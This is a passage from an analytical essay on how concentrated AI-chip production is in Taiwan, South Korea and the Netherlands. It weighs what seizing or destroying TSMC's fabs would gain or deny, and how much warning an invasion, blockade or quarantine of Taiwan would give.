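The Arizona fabs also depend on packaging in Taiwan. Fab 1 can make a processor die, but a die that needs CoWoS packaging generally has to go to Taiwan before it becomes an AI chip. TSMC started early work on a packaging plant in Phoenix in 2026, but did not announce which chips it will handle or when. Until such a plant opens, a halt to packaging in Taiwan would leave those dies unfinished.

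Production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by contrast, is centred in South Korea. In 2025 SK Hynix had somewhat more than half of the market, and Samsung and Micron had roughly a fifth each. SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea, which gives that country about 80 percent of the world's supply. Micron is American but makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan, so almost none of the supply is made in the United States.

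The OECD ranks China second to South Korea in commodity memory, which covers ordinary working memory and storage chips, but Chinese companies are only beginning to make HBM, so general memory figures do not help much for comparing countries' HBM production. New American memory plants are also some way off. Micron has postponed its first fab in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service.

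ASML assembles all EUV machines in the Netherlands, with mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources from California. If deliveries stopped, existing fabs could keep running their machines for a while but would eventually need parts and service, and new fabs could not open. ASML is also the only maker of the next version, High-NA EUV, which TSMC plans to adopt in 2030.

### The balance at each stage

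The table applies the share measure to each stage. Its last two columns combine countries, and both include Taiwan because the result depends most on which side its plants are counted on. "The United States and its partners" means every producer except China.

| Stage | Largest host and its share | That host against everyone else | United States and partners, with Taiwan | China, with Taiwan's plants |
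|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic below 20 nm | Taiwan, 45% | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Logic made with EUV | Taiwan, about 80% | 4 | No capacity outside | 4 |
| CoWoS-type packaging | Taiwan, about 90% | 9 | 9 or more | 9 or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, about 80% | 4 | Almost none outside | About 0.25 at most |
| EUV machines | Netherlands, 100% | No capacity outside | No capacity outside | 0 |

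Only the top row comes close to a balance between individual countries by the 1946 standard, and it includes many fabs that could not make a competitive AI chip. At every other stage, one host has at least four times the capacity of the rest of the world.

The imbalance between the two camps is far greater. From Beijing's perspective, the United States and its partners have almost the whole industry, much as Moscow expected Western governments to control most of the Authority's plants. Moving fabs from Taiwan to Arizona does not change this, since both places are already in the same camp. Such a move matters only if Taiwan's plants might stop working or change hands.

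If China gained Taiwan's plants intact, it would lead in leading-edge logic and packaging, but would still have little HBM and no EUV machine production. Each side's output of finished AI chips would be limited by its scarcest stage. If capacity at each stage now matches the others, nobody has stocks, and, generously, every captured plant keeps running, China and Taiwan together could finish at most about a fifth of the chips the world makes today, because they would have too little HBM. The other countries would have most of the memory but only a tenth of the packaging, so they could finish about a tenth. Around 70 percent of the world's output would be lost even with every plant open.

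Putting the American side in a single column also overstates its unity. If South Korea stayed neutral in a conflict and supplied neither side, the United States and its remaining partners would have only Micron's fifth of the world's HBM, even if they kept the use of every plant in Taiwan. The Dutch government could similarly limit new fabs, because it licenses ASML's exports.

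## What would a state gain by seizing a leading-edge fab?

Taiwan's fabs would add to China's capacity only if they kept running after a conquest, and TSMC's leaders say they would not. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable". His reason, as van Gerven reported in *TSMC chairman*, was that the fabs need a constant supply of materials, spare parts and software support from abroad.

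Liu had an interest in discouraging an attack, but even if he was right, his answer covers only the capability gain, which is what a state can produce with a seized fab. It leaves out denial, which is what everyone else loses when the fab stops supplying them. That loss occurs whether or not the seizer can run the plant.

### What a fab needs from outside

A fab's machines are highly automated, but engineers have to keep correcting the process because it drifts. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, mostly in Taiwan. Some would flee an invasion, and *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) reports that American officials have considered evacuating the company's engineers. China could force others to come to work, as Russia did for a time at Zaporizhzhia. Getting good work out of them would be harder, because an unwilling engineer can easily let a fault pass.

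The EUV machines also need constant service. Each one makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the debris slowly dirties the mirror that collects the light. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, the machines need "a small army of technicians" and would stop without them.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, comes mainly from Japan, and it spoils in storage, so a fab can't stockpile years' worth. In January 2019, a substandard batch of photoresist ruined tens of thousands of wafers at a TSMC fab in Tainan and cut the company's revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. A captured fab that switched to Chinese suppliers would have to test each new material and retune the process around it.

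Some inputs are easier to replace. Before 2022, Ukraine purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used in their older lithography lasers. Its two main producers stopped work after the Russian invasion, but fabs elsewhere kept running on stockpiles and neon from other suppliers. China produces a lot of neon itself.

TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel. The island usually stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which fuels many of its power stations. China could ship in fuel once the fighting stopped, but it would also have to repair any damage to the grid.

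The designs would be less of an obstacle at first. A fab prints chips from photomasks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and the masks for current products would already be in Taiwan. A conqueror could keep printing existing chips without permission from Nvidia or Apple, though it would get no new designs from them.

TSMC has tried to protect its data in case the Chinese government seizes its fab in Nanjing. According to Kumar, it keeps the fab's most sensitive files on servers in Taiwan and sends them over an encrypted line in a form that works only once. This would not help if Taiwan were conquered, because the servers are there.

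China would capture the main packaging plants along with the fabs, but without South Korean supplies, the packaging plants would run short of memory chips within weeks or months, depending on stocks.

Taiwan's government agrees with Liu. Its economics ministry has said that unstable power and a cut in foreign materials would soon paralyse the fabs even if nobody damaged them, according to yam News (2026). Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that without equipment such as ASML's there was "no way TSMC can continue its production", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct*.

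These obstacles depend on who seizes the plant. A state on good terms with the fab's suppliers would gain far more from it than one that had just started a war. If the United States took over TSMC's Arizona fabs in peacetime, the grid would be intact, and ASML and the Japanese suppliers might well keep delivering. The American government would still need TSMC's engineers to improve the process and its Taiwanese plants to package the chips.

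### Recovery after real stoppages

Fabs have stopped suddenly before, and their owners' recoveries give a rough minimum for how long a captured one would be out of action.

| Plant | What happened | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake, but no power cut and no damage to EUV machines | Three days, with some wafers scrapped |
| Kioxia and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | About a month |
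| Samsung, Austin, Texas, February 2021 | Shutdown when a winter storm cut the power supply | About six weeks |
| Renesas, Naka, Japan, March 2021 | Fire that damaged about two dozen machines | About three months |

Losing power did more harm than the earthquake. A fab needs power to keep its air clean and its chemicals at the right temperature. When the power fails, the fab can lose the wafers inside its machines and has to clean and recalibrate the machines. The Yokkaichi memory-chip plant lost about a month of normal production because of the 13-minute power cut.

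In all four cases the owners had their own staff, a working grid and suppliers who rushed to help. A conqueror would probably have none of these, and the damage could be much worse. According to yam News, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told CBS that a war would destroy the company along with everything else.

### How soon new chips would arrive

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and spends three months or more in the fab. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's supply of AI chips, puts the time from finished wafer to shipped AI chip at about ten weeks. Testing and cutting up the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight.

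A wafer started the day after a capture would therefore take 13 + 10 = 23 weeks, or just over five months, to become a usable chip, even if nothing went wrong. If repairs took three months first, as at Renesas, the wait would be about eight months. The consultants of 1946 expected a seized atomic plant to yield nothing decisive for "a year or more". A fab would take that long only if repairs and shortages stopped production for about seven months. They probably would after an invasion, and the fab might never return to leading-edge work.

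Chips already in packaging are an exception. Their memory is attached, and a conqueror could finish some of them within weeks if the packaging lines survived. They resemble the stockpiles that Lilienthal's board wanted the Authority to keep small, because whoever seizes them can skip the slowest part of production.

"Useful output" is also harder to define for chips than for bombs. A conqueror's gain from AI chips grows gradually with their number, because one chip is worth very little on its own, whereas a single bomb can destroy a city.

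### Switching off the lithography machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the South China Morning Post's version of the story, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades Taiwan*, American officials had raised concerns about the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had reassured the Dutch that it could shut the machines down. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

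The sources were anonymous, and both companies declined to comment. The claim is plausible, since the machines already depend on outside software support, but nobody has shown publicly how long skilled engineers with physical access to the machines would need to get them running again. Some headlines called the feature a self-destruct, although the report described only disabling the machines.

Forden and Thomson had suggested something similar for foreign centrifuges in Iran. Unlike blowing up a fab's machines, switching them off would presumably let the owner restart them after a false alarm or a failed invasion. But it would disable less, because it applies only to EUV machines. The older lithography machines would keep working, and chips already in packaging would be unaffected.

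### Counting the gain and the denial

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison of what a conqueror would gain with what everyone else would lose. The figures are in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak computing speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90 percent confidence ranges span about a factor of two.

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which about 16 million were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates total 3.9 million H100-equivalents for July to September 2025. Without Huawei's chips, the total is 3.8 million, or about 290,000 a week.

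Suppose China captured Taiwan at the start of 2026, when output was still at that rate. Suppose also that Taiwan made all of those chips, which slightly overstates its role because Arizona makes some of the processor dies. Everyone else would lose 52 weeks of output in the first year, or about 15 million H100-equivalents. The table shows what China might finish, allowing 13 weeks for a wafer to go through the fab.

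| What the conqueror finishes | Weeks of output | H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold worldwide by end of 2025 | Others' first-year loss divided by the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already in packaging | 8 | 2.3 million | 12% | 6.5 |
| Those, plus finished wafers awaiting packaging | 10 | 2.9 million | 14% | 5.2 |
| Those, plus all wafers inside the fabs | 23 | 6.7 million | 33% | 2.3 |
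| Those, plus three months of new wafers | 36 | 10.4 million | 52% | 1.4 |

The top two rows require working packaging lines but no working fab. The third requires the fabs to run for about three more months, and the fourth for about six. The lower rows also hold only if the conqueror finds enough memory, which it almost certainly would not. The first row is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because fighting or a power cut would ruin some of the chips.

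Denial exceeds gain in every row. The ratio between them is 52/*w*, where *w* is the number of weeks' output that the conqueror finishes, so it depends on timing but not on Epoch AI's estimate of weekly output. Epoch has also used a gap of about 16 weeks between making the logic dies and shipping the chips, which would raise the gain in the second row to 4.6 million and lower the ratio to about 3.3.

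The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the loss to others could hardly come out smaller than the conqueror's gain. A conqueror can finish at most a year's normal output in a year, and the calculation assumes that the others receive nothing. Comparing the captured chips with what each side already has is more informative.

Huawei's sales since 2024 and those of the Nvidia models built for the Chinese market total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. China's real stock was larger, because this total leaves out smuggled chips, other Chinese designers' chips and standard Nvidia chips sold before export controls. The 2.3 million captured chips could still have doubled or tripled that stock. They would also have provided more computing power than any single AI company had at the time. OpenAI, the largest user, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December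 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A second table covers both sides for a year, in millions of H100-equivalents. It uses the 1.1 million as China's starting stock and assumes that Huawei keeps selling at its 2025 rate.

| After one year | China | Everyone else | Everyone else's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.6 | 33.9 | 21 to 1 |
| Fabs stop and China captures no chips | 1.6 | 18.9 | 12 to 1 |
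| Fabs stop and China finishes 2.3 million chips | 3.9 | 18.9 | 5 to 1 |

Stopping the fabs would nearly halve the others' lead even if China captured nothing. A government that cared mainly about its position in AI relative to the United States might count that as a gain. Tom's Hardware also says that depriving a rival of chips could be a motive for attack even if China knew it could not use the fabs. The 1946 plan did not have this problem, because seizing one of several similar plants would have left the others working.

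This would hurt China too. Liu said in 2022 that China accounted for about 10 percent of TSMC's business and would suddenly lose its most advanced components (Taipei Times, 2022). But the United States has since restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, so China has less to lose in AI than in phones and other consumer goods.

The other states could not recover quickly. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but more than 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS-type packaging. Fabs in South Korea and the United States could therefore make many of the missing dies if they gave up phone and laptop chips. But designers would first have to adapt their chips to Samsung's or Intel's processes, which usually takes a year or more, and somebody would have to build the packaging lines. The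 capacity that could be diverted to AI chips is also shrinking. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced logic as Nvidia's newer Rubin chips move to 3 nanometres.

All of these quantities have grown since. NVIDIA's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, 110 percent more than a year earlier, so an attack today would probably interrupt the production of at least twice as many chips. The proportions are unlikely to have changed much, because the installed stock has grown too.

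### What a conqueror might gain later

A seized fab could be valuable even if it never produced another leading-edge wafer. Chinese companies cannot buy EUV machines, and Taiwan has more of them than anywhere else. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Even if ASML had disabled the captured machines, such a team could take them apart for study or use their mirrors and lasers as parts. It could not easily copy the German-made mirrors, which are among the most precise objects in the world.

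The older equipment might help China sooner. TSMC's plants hold many etching, deposition and inspection tools that Chinese engineers know how to use. China could move these tools to fabs on the mainland, although they would still need spare parts from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers.

A state may gain the most from a fab's engineers. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017, when SMIC's best process was 28 nanometres. About five years later, SMIC was making chips of roughly 7 nanometres. Liang was not solely responsible, since SMIC also had thousands of other engineers and heavy state funding. But conquering Taiwan could give China hundreds of people with comparable or more recent experience, along with TSMC's records of what had failed.

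Some people in China's Taiwan-policy circles have thought about how to keep those engineers. According to yam News, a Beijing social media account on Taiwan affairs proposed that after unification TSMC should keep control of its business and gain closer access to the mainland's market. The account presented this as reassurance for the company and for ordinary families. It would also be practical, because a conqueror would need cooperation from the staff and, eventually, from foreign suppliers.

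These gains would take years, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of their size. But Liu's argument does not rule them out, because they do not depend on the fabs running.

### The proposal to destroy the fabs

Destroying the fabs would remove most of what a conqueror could gain from the buildings and machines. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to do this if China invaded.

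The 2021 paper "Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" argued that China could probably take Taiwan even if American forces intervened, so the threat of defeat was becoming a weaker deterrent. It said the United States and Taiwan should instead make conquest too damaging to China to be worthwhile, by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants. China relied heavily on imported chips, so the paper argued that losing TSMC would cripple Chinese technology companies during the war and for years afterwards.

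Taiwan would find it hard to make China believe a threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants. Once an invasion had begun, the threat would already have failed, and carrying it out would destroy the livelihoods of Taiwan's own people. McKinney and Harris therefore suggested a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once an invasion was confirmed, together with plans to evacuate chip engineers. They cited Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany. They also suggested that Taiwan plan missile strikes on chip plants in mainland China, and that the United States lead an embargo on chips.

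An automatic mechanism makes the threat more believable, but it has to distinguish an invasion from a blockade, a large exercise or a cyberattack. If it went off by mistake, it would do the damage it was supposed to prevent. The authors accepted that the plan meant preparing to destroy vital Taiwanese infrastructure at great cost, but thought this far less terrible than a war between great powers. They thought no single punishment would be enough, and also proposed pairing the threats with a US promise not to support formal independence for Taiwan.

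McKinney and Harris designed their plan to avoid relying on American military force, so Kumar's claim that the journal advocated bombing the fabs is not quite accurate. Some American politicians and officials later went further. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands, and compared the situation to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. According to yam News, he later insisted that only China would destroy TSMC. Seth Moulton, a congressman, mentioned blowing up TSMC in May 2023 as one idea for deterrence, without endorsing it.

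Before becoming the Pentagon's top policy official in 2025, Elbridge Colby said that destroying TSMC was imperative if China was about to capture it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. In the same report, he said the decision should not be left to Taiwan.

Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. Chen argued in 2022 that nobody needed to blow up the fabs, because they would stop without foreign supplies. After Moulton's remarks, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate another country bombing Taiwan's facilities.

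*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, warns that demolishing TSMC's fabs could hurt Taiwan more than China. It argues that losing TSMC would also weaken Taiwan's defence, because Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for missiles. This is a fairly weak objection, since most missiles use older chips and a new wafer would take months to become a usable part. The article makes a better case for an embargo, which could deny China chips without destroying Taiwan's main industry.

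Chen's argument and the embargo proposal both leave out what an invader would keep. An embargo can stop a captured fab from running, but it cannot take back the chips in packaging, the machines or the company's records. Demolition could destroy many of these, but not the engineers' knowledge. It would also make the loss last much longer for everyone else, because an intact fab could resume production if the invasion failed or the two sides settled, while a new one takes years to build.

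## How likely is an attack on Taiwan, and would it give clear warning?

The Chinese government regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could describe conquering the fabs as a seizure by the host country. When American intelligence agencies published their view of the invasion risk in March 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that Taiwan was "China's internal affair", according to AFP's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026). Beijing would presumably say the same if its soldiers occupied a fab in Tainan.

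A host country under the 1946 plan would have given up this argument by signing the treaty, but China has made no such commitment about TSMC. Since 2005, Chinese law has authorised "non-peaceful means" to stop Taiwan from formally separating. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. It has no seat at the United Nations, so a friendly government would have to take Taiwan's case to the Security Council, where China has a veto.

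A host that seized one of the Authority's plants would also be taking property from every member state, whereas a conquest of Taiwan would mainly hurt Taiwan and its largest company. Other governments would have to decide whether to go to war over someone else's loss.

Conquest also changes the arithmetic of the balance. A host seizure leaves every other state with the plants it had before, whereas a conqueror takes plants from one of them. If a state with a share *s* of the world's capacity captures a further share *c*, its position against everyone else is

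(*s* + *c*) / (1 − *s* − *c*).

If five hosts have equal capacity, a state that seizes only its own plant has 0.25 times the combined capacity of the others. Capturing one neighbour's plant as well raises this to 0.67 times, and capturing two raises it to 1.5 times. A distribution that gives no host a reason to seize its own plant can therefore still fail if one host is strong enough to overrun two others.

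When a host country seizes a plant, the crisis starts when its soldiers arrive, and other states then have months before the plant yields anything useful. A conqueror's troops reach the plant later in the crisis, after a landing or a surrender, so any useful warning has to come before they arrive, as at Zaporizhzhia.

If China conquered Taiwan, it would also have to govern it. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes a 2024 paper in which scholars in the Chinese city of Xiamen admitted that Taiwanese opposition to unification had deepened and that many Chinese officials barely understood the island. This gives Beijing a reason to prefer a negotiated surrender to a battle, and pressure for a surrender may look quite different from preparation for an invasion.

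### Estimates of the risk

American agencies have not published a percentage chance of an attack. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, judged in its March threat assessment that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. It added that Chinese officials saw a high risk that a landing would fail. This is a judgment about intentions, based on secret intelligence, and leaders can change their intentions without building new ships.

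The Pentagon's latest report on China's military, dated 23 December 2025 (Erickson, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, 2025), is mainly about capability. According to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the US military believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. But Chinese leaders were still unsure that their forces could seize the island while holding off the United States, the Taipei Times reported. These preparations are compatible with the US assessment that China is not planning to invade in 2027, because an army can prepare for a war that its government has no plan to start.

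By October 2026 some American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). The story relies on four unnamed people, who said that purges had delayed the Chinese military. The commission that runs it has only two active members left, down from seven. The sources also thought Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election first. They expected the risk to rise if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth term in a row.

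Outside specialists disagree about the threat. Some told The Washington Times (2026) that the March assessment was wrong about Chinese plans. *Los límites del poder militar de China* (Bonzo, 2026) reports that Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, doubts that China could succeed soon, given its weak logistics and its opponents' technology.

The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, complained, more usefully, that the published assessment analysed only an invasion. Senator Tammy Duckworth said in July 2026 that an economic blockade in 2028 might be more likely, perhaps under the guise of maritime safety, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026). A blockade or quarantine could stop the fabs, and in November a commission that advises Congress on China warned that Beijing was developing ways to impose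 either without necessarily invading the island, as 張柏源 of the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported.

Surveys of experts sound more alarming. When the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, polled about 350 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2024, 65 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That is the share who agreed, not the chance of an attack, so someone who put the odds at 55 percent counted the same as someone who was certain. Even a 65 percent chance over ten years, spread evenly, would be about 10 percent a year, because the chance of ten years without an attack would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

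In an early 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, about nine in ten of the American experts surveyed thought China had the ability to quarantine Taiwan and eight in ten thought it could carry out a blockade, but only about a quarter thought it could carry out an invasion.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus collect probability estimates and score them afterwards, but their questions need exact terms. A question about a full-scale invasion would normally be settled as "no" if China stopped Taiwan's gas tankers but landed no troops.

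The official estimates agree fairly well that an invasion in 2027 is unlikely, but they cover later years in much less detail. Those years matter more for deciding where to build a fab, because a plant started now will probably not produce chips until 2030 or later.

### How early an invasion would show

An invasion fleet is hard to hide. One of the American officials in The Straits Times story compared an invasion to the Normandy landings. Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that China's major campaigns would give "telltale signs". Satellite images could show ships loading and ferries leaving their usual routes, probably weeks before a full landing.

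Many of the preparations for an attack are already visible. Shugart (2026) writes in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* that China has spent years modifying civilian ferries to launch armoured vehicles, building equipment to land forces without a port, and hardening dozens of air bases. Ha (2026) judges in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* that China is probably also getting better at mobilising civilian resources for war. These preparations show what China might be able to do, but because they have gone on for years, more of them would be little evidence that anyone has chosen a date.

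Exercises make the signs even harder to interpret. In November 2025 the congressional commission passed on a warning from American and Taiwanese officers that Chinese forces could begin a blockade within "a matter of hours" and would need little time to switch to an attack. The Taipei Times reported that the commission saw no sign of an imminent attack but thought the United States could no longer count on ample time to prepare.

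An example with invented figures shows how much exercises can weaken a warning. Suppose other governments put the chance of a Chinese attack in a given season at 2 percent, and a sign such as ferries loading vehicles comes before 90 percent of attacks. The more often exercises produce the same sign in peaceful seasons, the less it should alarm them.

| Peaceful seasons in which the sign also appears | Chance of attack once governments see it |
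|---|---|
| 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 6% |

China can therefore move down the table without hiding anything, just by rehearsing more often.

Governments have misread larger signs than these. In July 1990 Iraq massed about 100,000 troops on the border of Kuwait, where American satellites could see them. Several Arab leaders and many officials in Washington thought Iraq was bluffing to get money. Iraq invaded on 2 August and soon declared Kuwait its nineteenth province, a claim close to the one Beijing would make about Taiwan. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American officials read the build-up correctly and publicly warned of an invasion for months, but some European governments doubted them until the last days.

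Stored fuel would hardly matter in an invasion. Missile strikes or damage to the grid would probably stop the fabs within hours or days.

### What the blockade games found

CSIS also ran 26 war games on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, set in 2028 and described in *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025). China could use four levels of force. At the lowest, its coastguard and maritime militia boarded merchant ships without firing. The second level involved submarines and mines, the third open attacks at sea, and the fourth a wider war that could include strikes on American and Japanese bases. Taiwan and the United States also had four levels, ranging from a Taiwanese defence close to shore to American strikes on the Chinese mainland.

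In 21 of the games, the organisers fixed both sides' escalation levels in advance. In the other five, the players could escalate as they liked. Players made decisions a week at a time, for up to 20 weeks, while a model calculated which ships got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate from their cargo.

Taiwan could defeat the boarding campaign without help. When China used submarines and mines and American forces stayed out, China destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for Taiwan. When American forces joined in, convoys usually kept the island supplied, but losses were heavy. In one game described at the launch, electricity fell to 35 percent of normal before recovering, and Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships. Two of the five free games ended in general war.

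The games don't measure how likely a blockade is, because the organisers assumed that China had chosen one and that Taiwan would resist. They also left open how other governments would interpret the first boardings. Jacob Heim of the RAND Corporation, who played on the Chinese side, said this question of framing kept coming up during his game.

A blockade would at least give warning of a later invasion, though that warning could come too late for the fabs. Cancian concluded that a blockade was a poor way to begin an invasion, because it would alert other countries and China could lose ships and aircraft it would need for the landing.

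### How long the fabs could run

If no ships got through, Taiwan would run out of natural gas in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in twenty weeks. Gas generates almost half of the island's electricity and coal another 30 percent, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington (FDD 2025).

TSMC normally uses a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. With the gas gone and about half the supply left, that would be roughly a fifth of what remained, and the government could keep the fabs running by cutting off other users. The researchers expected electricity to fall to about 20 percent of normal once the coal was gone too, which they said at the launch would happen in week nine. TSMC's usual demand would then be half of the total. At that level all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity,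 war game warns* (Defense News, 2025).

Stored fuel could therefore keep the fabs going for between ten days and two months, depending on how much the government was willing to take from other users. Larger reserves would help. In the no-ships calculation, a Taiwan that had prepared still had 80 percent of its electricity in week eight. Taiwanese law will require 14 days of gas reserves by 2027, according to Domino Theory's *How long Taiwan can keep its lights on*, but the requirement adds only a few days.

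Some materials might run out before the fuel, but TSMC doesn't publish how many weeks of photoresist or speciality gases it holds. Aircraft can carry photoresist in and finished chips out, so a sea-only blockade would leave part of the trade open. If China closed the air routes too, customers would stop receiving chips on the first day, even if every fab kept running.

Cancian suggests that the United States could wait a week or two before attacking Chinese forces, to allow time to form a coalition. By then most or all of Taiwan's natural gas would be gone. The consultants on the 1946 atomic plan expected governments to have about a year to respond.

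### Quarantine and slower pressure

In a customs-style quarantine, China would claim to be enforcing its own laws. It might order ships bound for Taiwan to stop at a Chinese port for inspection, and send its coastguard after those that refused. Swift told the CSIS audience that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not, and that China could call its action a sovereign matter even if it looked military. The Kennedy administration had a similar reason for calling its naval cordon around Cuba a quarantine in 1962. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, points out that the label would make it harder for other governments to agree on what justified a response.

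A quarantine could start with almost no build-up, because Chinese coastguard ships already patrol near Taiwan. Outsiders would notice it quickly from public ship-tracking data, but they might spend weeks arguing about what it was. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute expected China to gain an early advantage while Washington decided how to classify the quarantine legally. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, who opposes fighting for Taiwan, thought even a blockade might stay on the front pages for only a week.

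The effect on the fabs would depend largely on whether shipowners accepted Chinese inspections. If they did, gas and materials would keep arriving and the fabs could run indefinitely, although Beijing would gain some control over Taiwan's trade. If shipowners stayed away, as they did in the CSIS scenario after China seized several ships, Taiwan would have the same ten days of gas as in a declared blockade.

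In the summer of 2025, FDD and a Taiwanese research centre ran an exercise in Taipei that simulated a slower squeeze on Taiwan's energy. FDD ran follow-up exercises with European officials in Britain and with members of a Senate committee, according to its *Power Under Pressure* (2025). The side playing China used administrative and regulatory pressure, backed by cyberattacks, instead of a sudden blockade. FDD called this strategy "exhaustion, not escalation". If it cut off most of Taiwan's gas, the island would lose half its grid capacity and have to choose between public services and manufacturers such as TSMC, the Taipei Times reported.

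An exercise like this can show that a campaign is conceivable, but it is weak evidence about whether one would give clear warning. The participants knew from the start that they were dealing with Chinese coercion, whereas real governments might need months to recognize it.

Ordinary shortages would add to the doubt, because a tanker could be late for reasons unrelated to an attack. In 2026, for example, war in the Middle East reduced gas exports from Qatar and threatened the supplies that power the chip industries of Taiwan and South Korea, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026).

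Cyberattacks may give no warning, and investigators can take weeks to trace them. Fuel reserves don't protect against an attack that disables the grid, and a fab can need weeks to recover from even a short power cut, as happened at Yokkaichi after a 13-minute cut.

The times in this table are rough, and for an invasion or a cyberattack they are little more than informed guesses.

| Course | How early others would see it | How clearly they would read it | How long the fabs could run |
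|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Probably weeks ahead for a full landing | Open to doubt until the attack, then plain | Hours or days |
| Declared blockade | Perhaps only hours ahead | Clear once China declares it | Ten days to two months |
| Customs-style quarantine | Little or no notice | Open to dispute for weeks | Indefinitely if ships comply, otherwise as in a blockade |
| Political or cyber pressure | Often only afterwards | Poorly, and the culprit may be uncertain | Indefinitely, unless the power fails |

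### Would international ownership make the signal clearer?

If an international authority owned the fabs in Taiwan and employed people from thirty countries there, an invasion would affect the property and citizens of all thirty. China would find it much harder to call the invasion an internal affair, especially if it had signed the treaty. Governments that don't recognise Taiwan could protest about their own plant without taking a position on the island's status.

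Other countries already have property and citizens in Taiwan without an international authority. Foreign investors hold roughly 70 percent of TSMC's shares, and the American company Micron owns memory plants there. More than 800,000 migrant workers, mostly from Southeast Asia, live on the island. Government ownership would probably still add some protection, because a government may care more about its own factory than about its citizens' shares. But at Suez, Britain's large stake in the canal company gave it a motive to fight and did not determine how the American government viewed the seizure.

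International staff would be useful witnesses only while they stayed. Their governments might well order them out during a crisis, and Beijing could take their departure as a sign that the other side was preparing for war. If they stayed, China could hold them hostage, as Iraq held foreigners in 1990.

International ownership of the fabs would do little to make an invasion easier to recognize. The ships and missiles would be obvious without reports from the Authority's staff. Before the attack, the uncertainty would be about China's intentions, as it was about Iraq's in 1990, and international ownership would not resolve it.

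Other states most need a clearer signal in a quarantine, but international ownership would help least there, because China could impose one without sending soldiers near the plants. China could even let the Authority's supplies through if the ships cleared Chinese customs first. The Authority would then have to either accept Chinese jurisdiction over its deliveries or let the fabs run short of supplies, and its members would probably disagree about which was worse.

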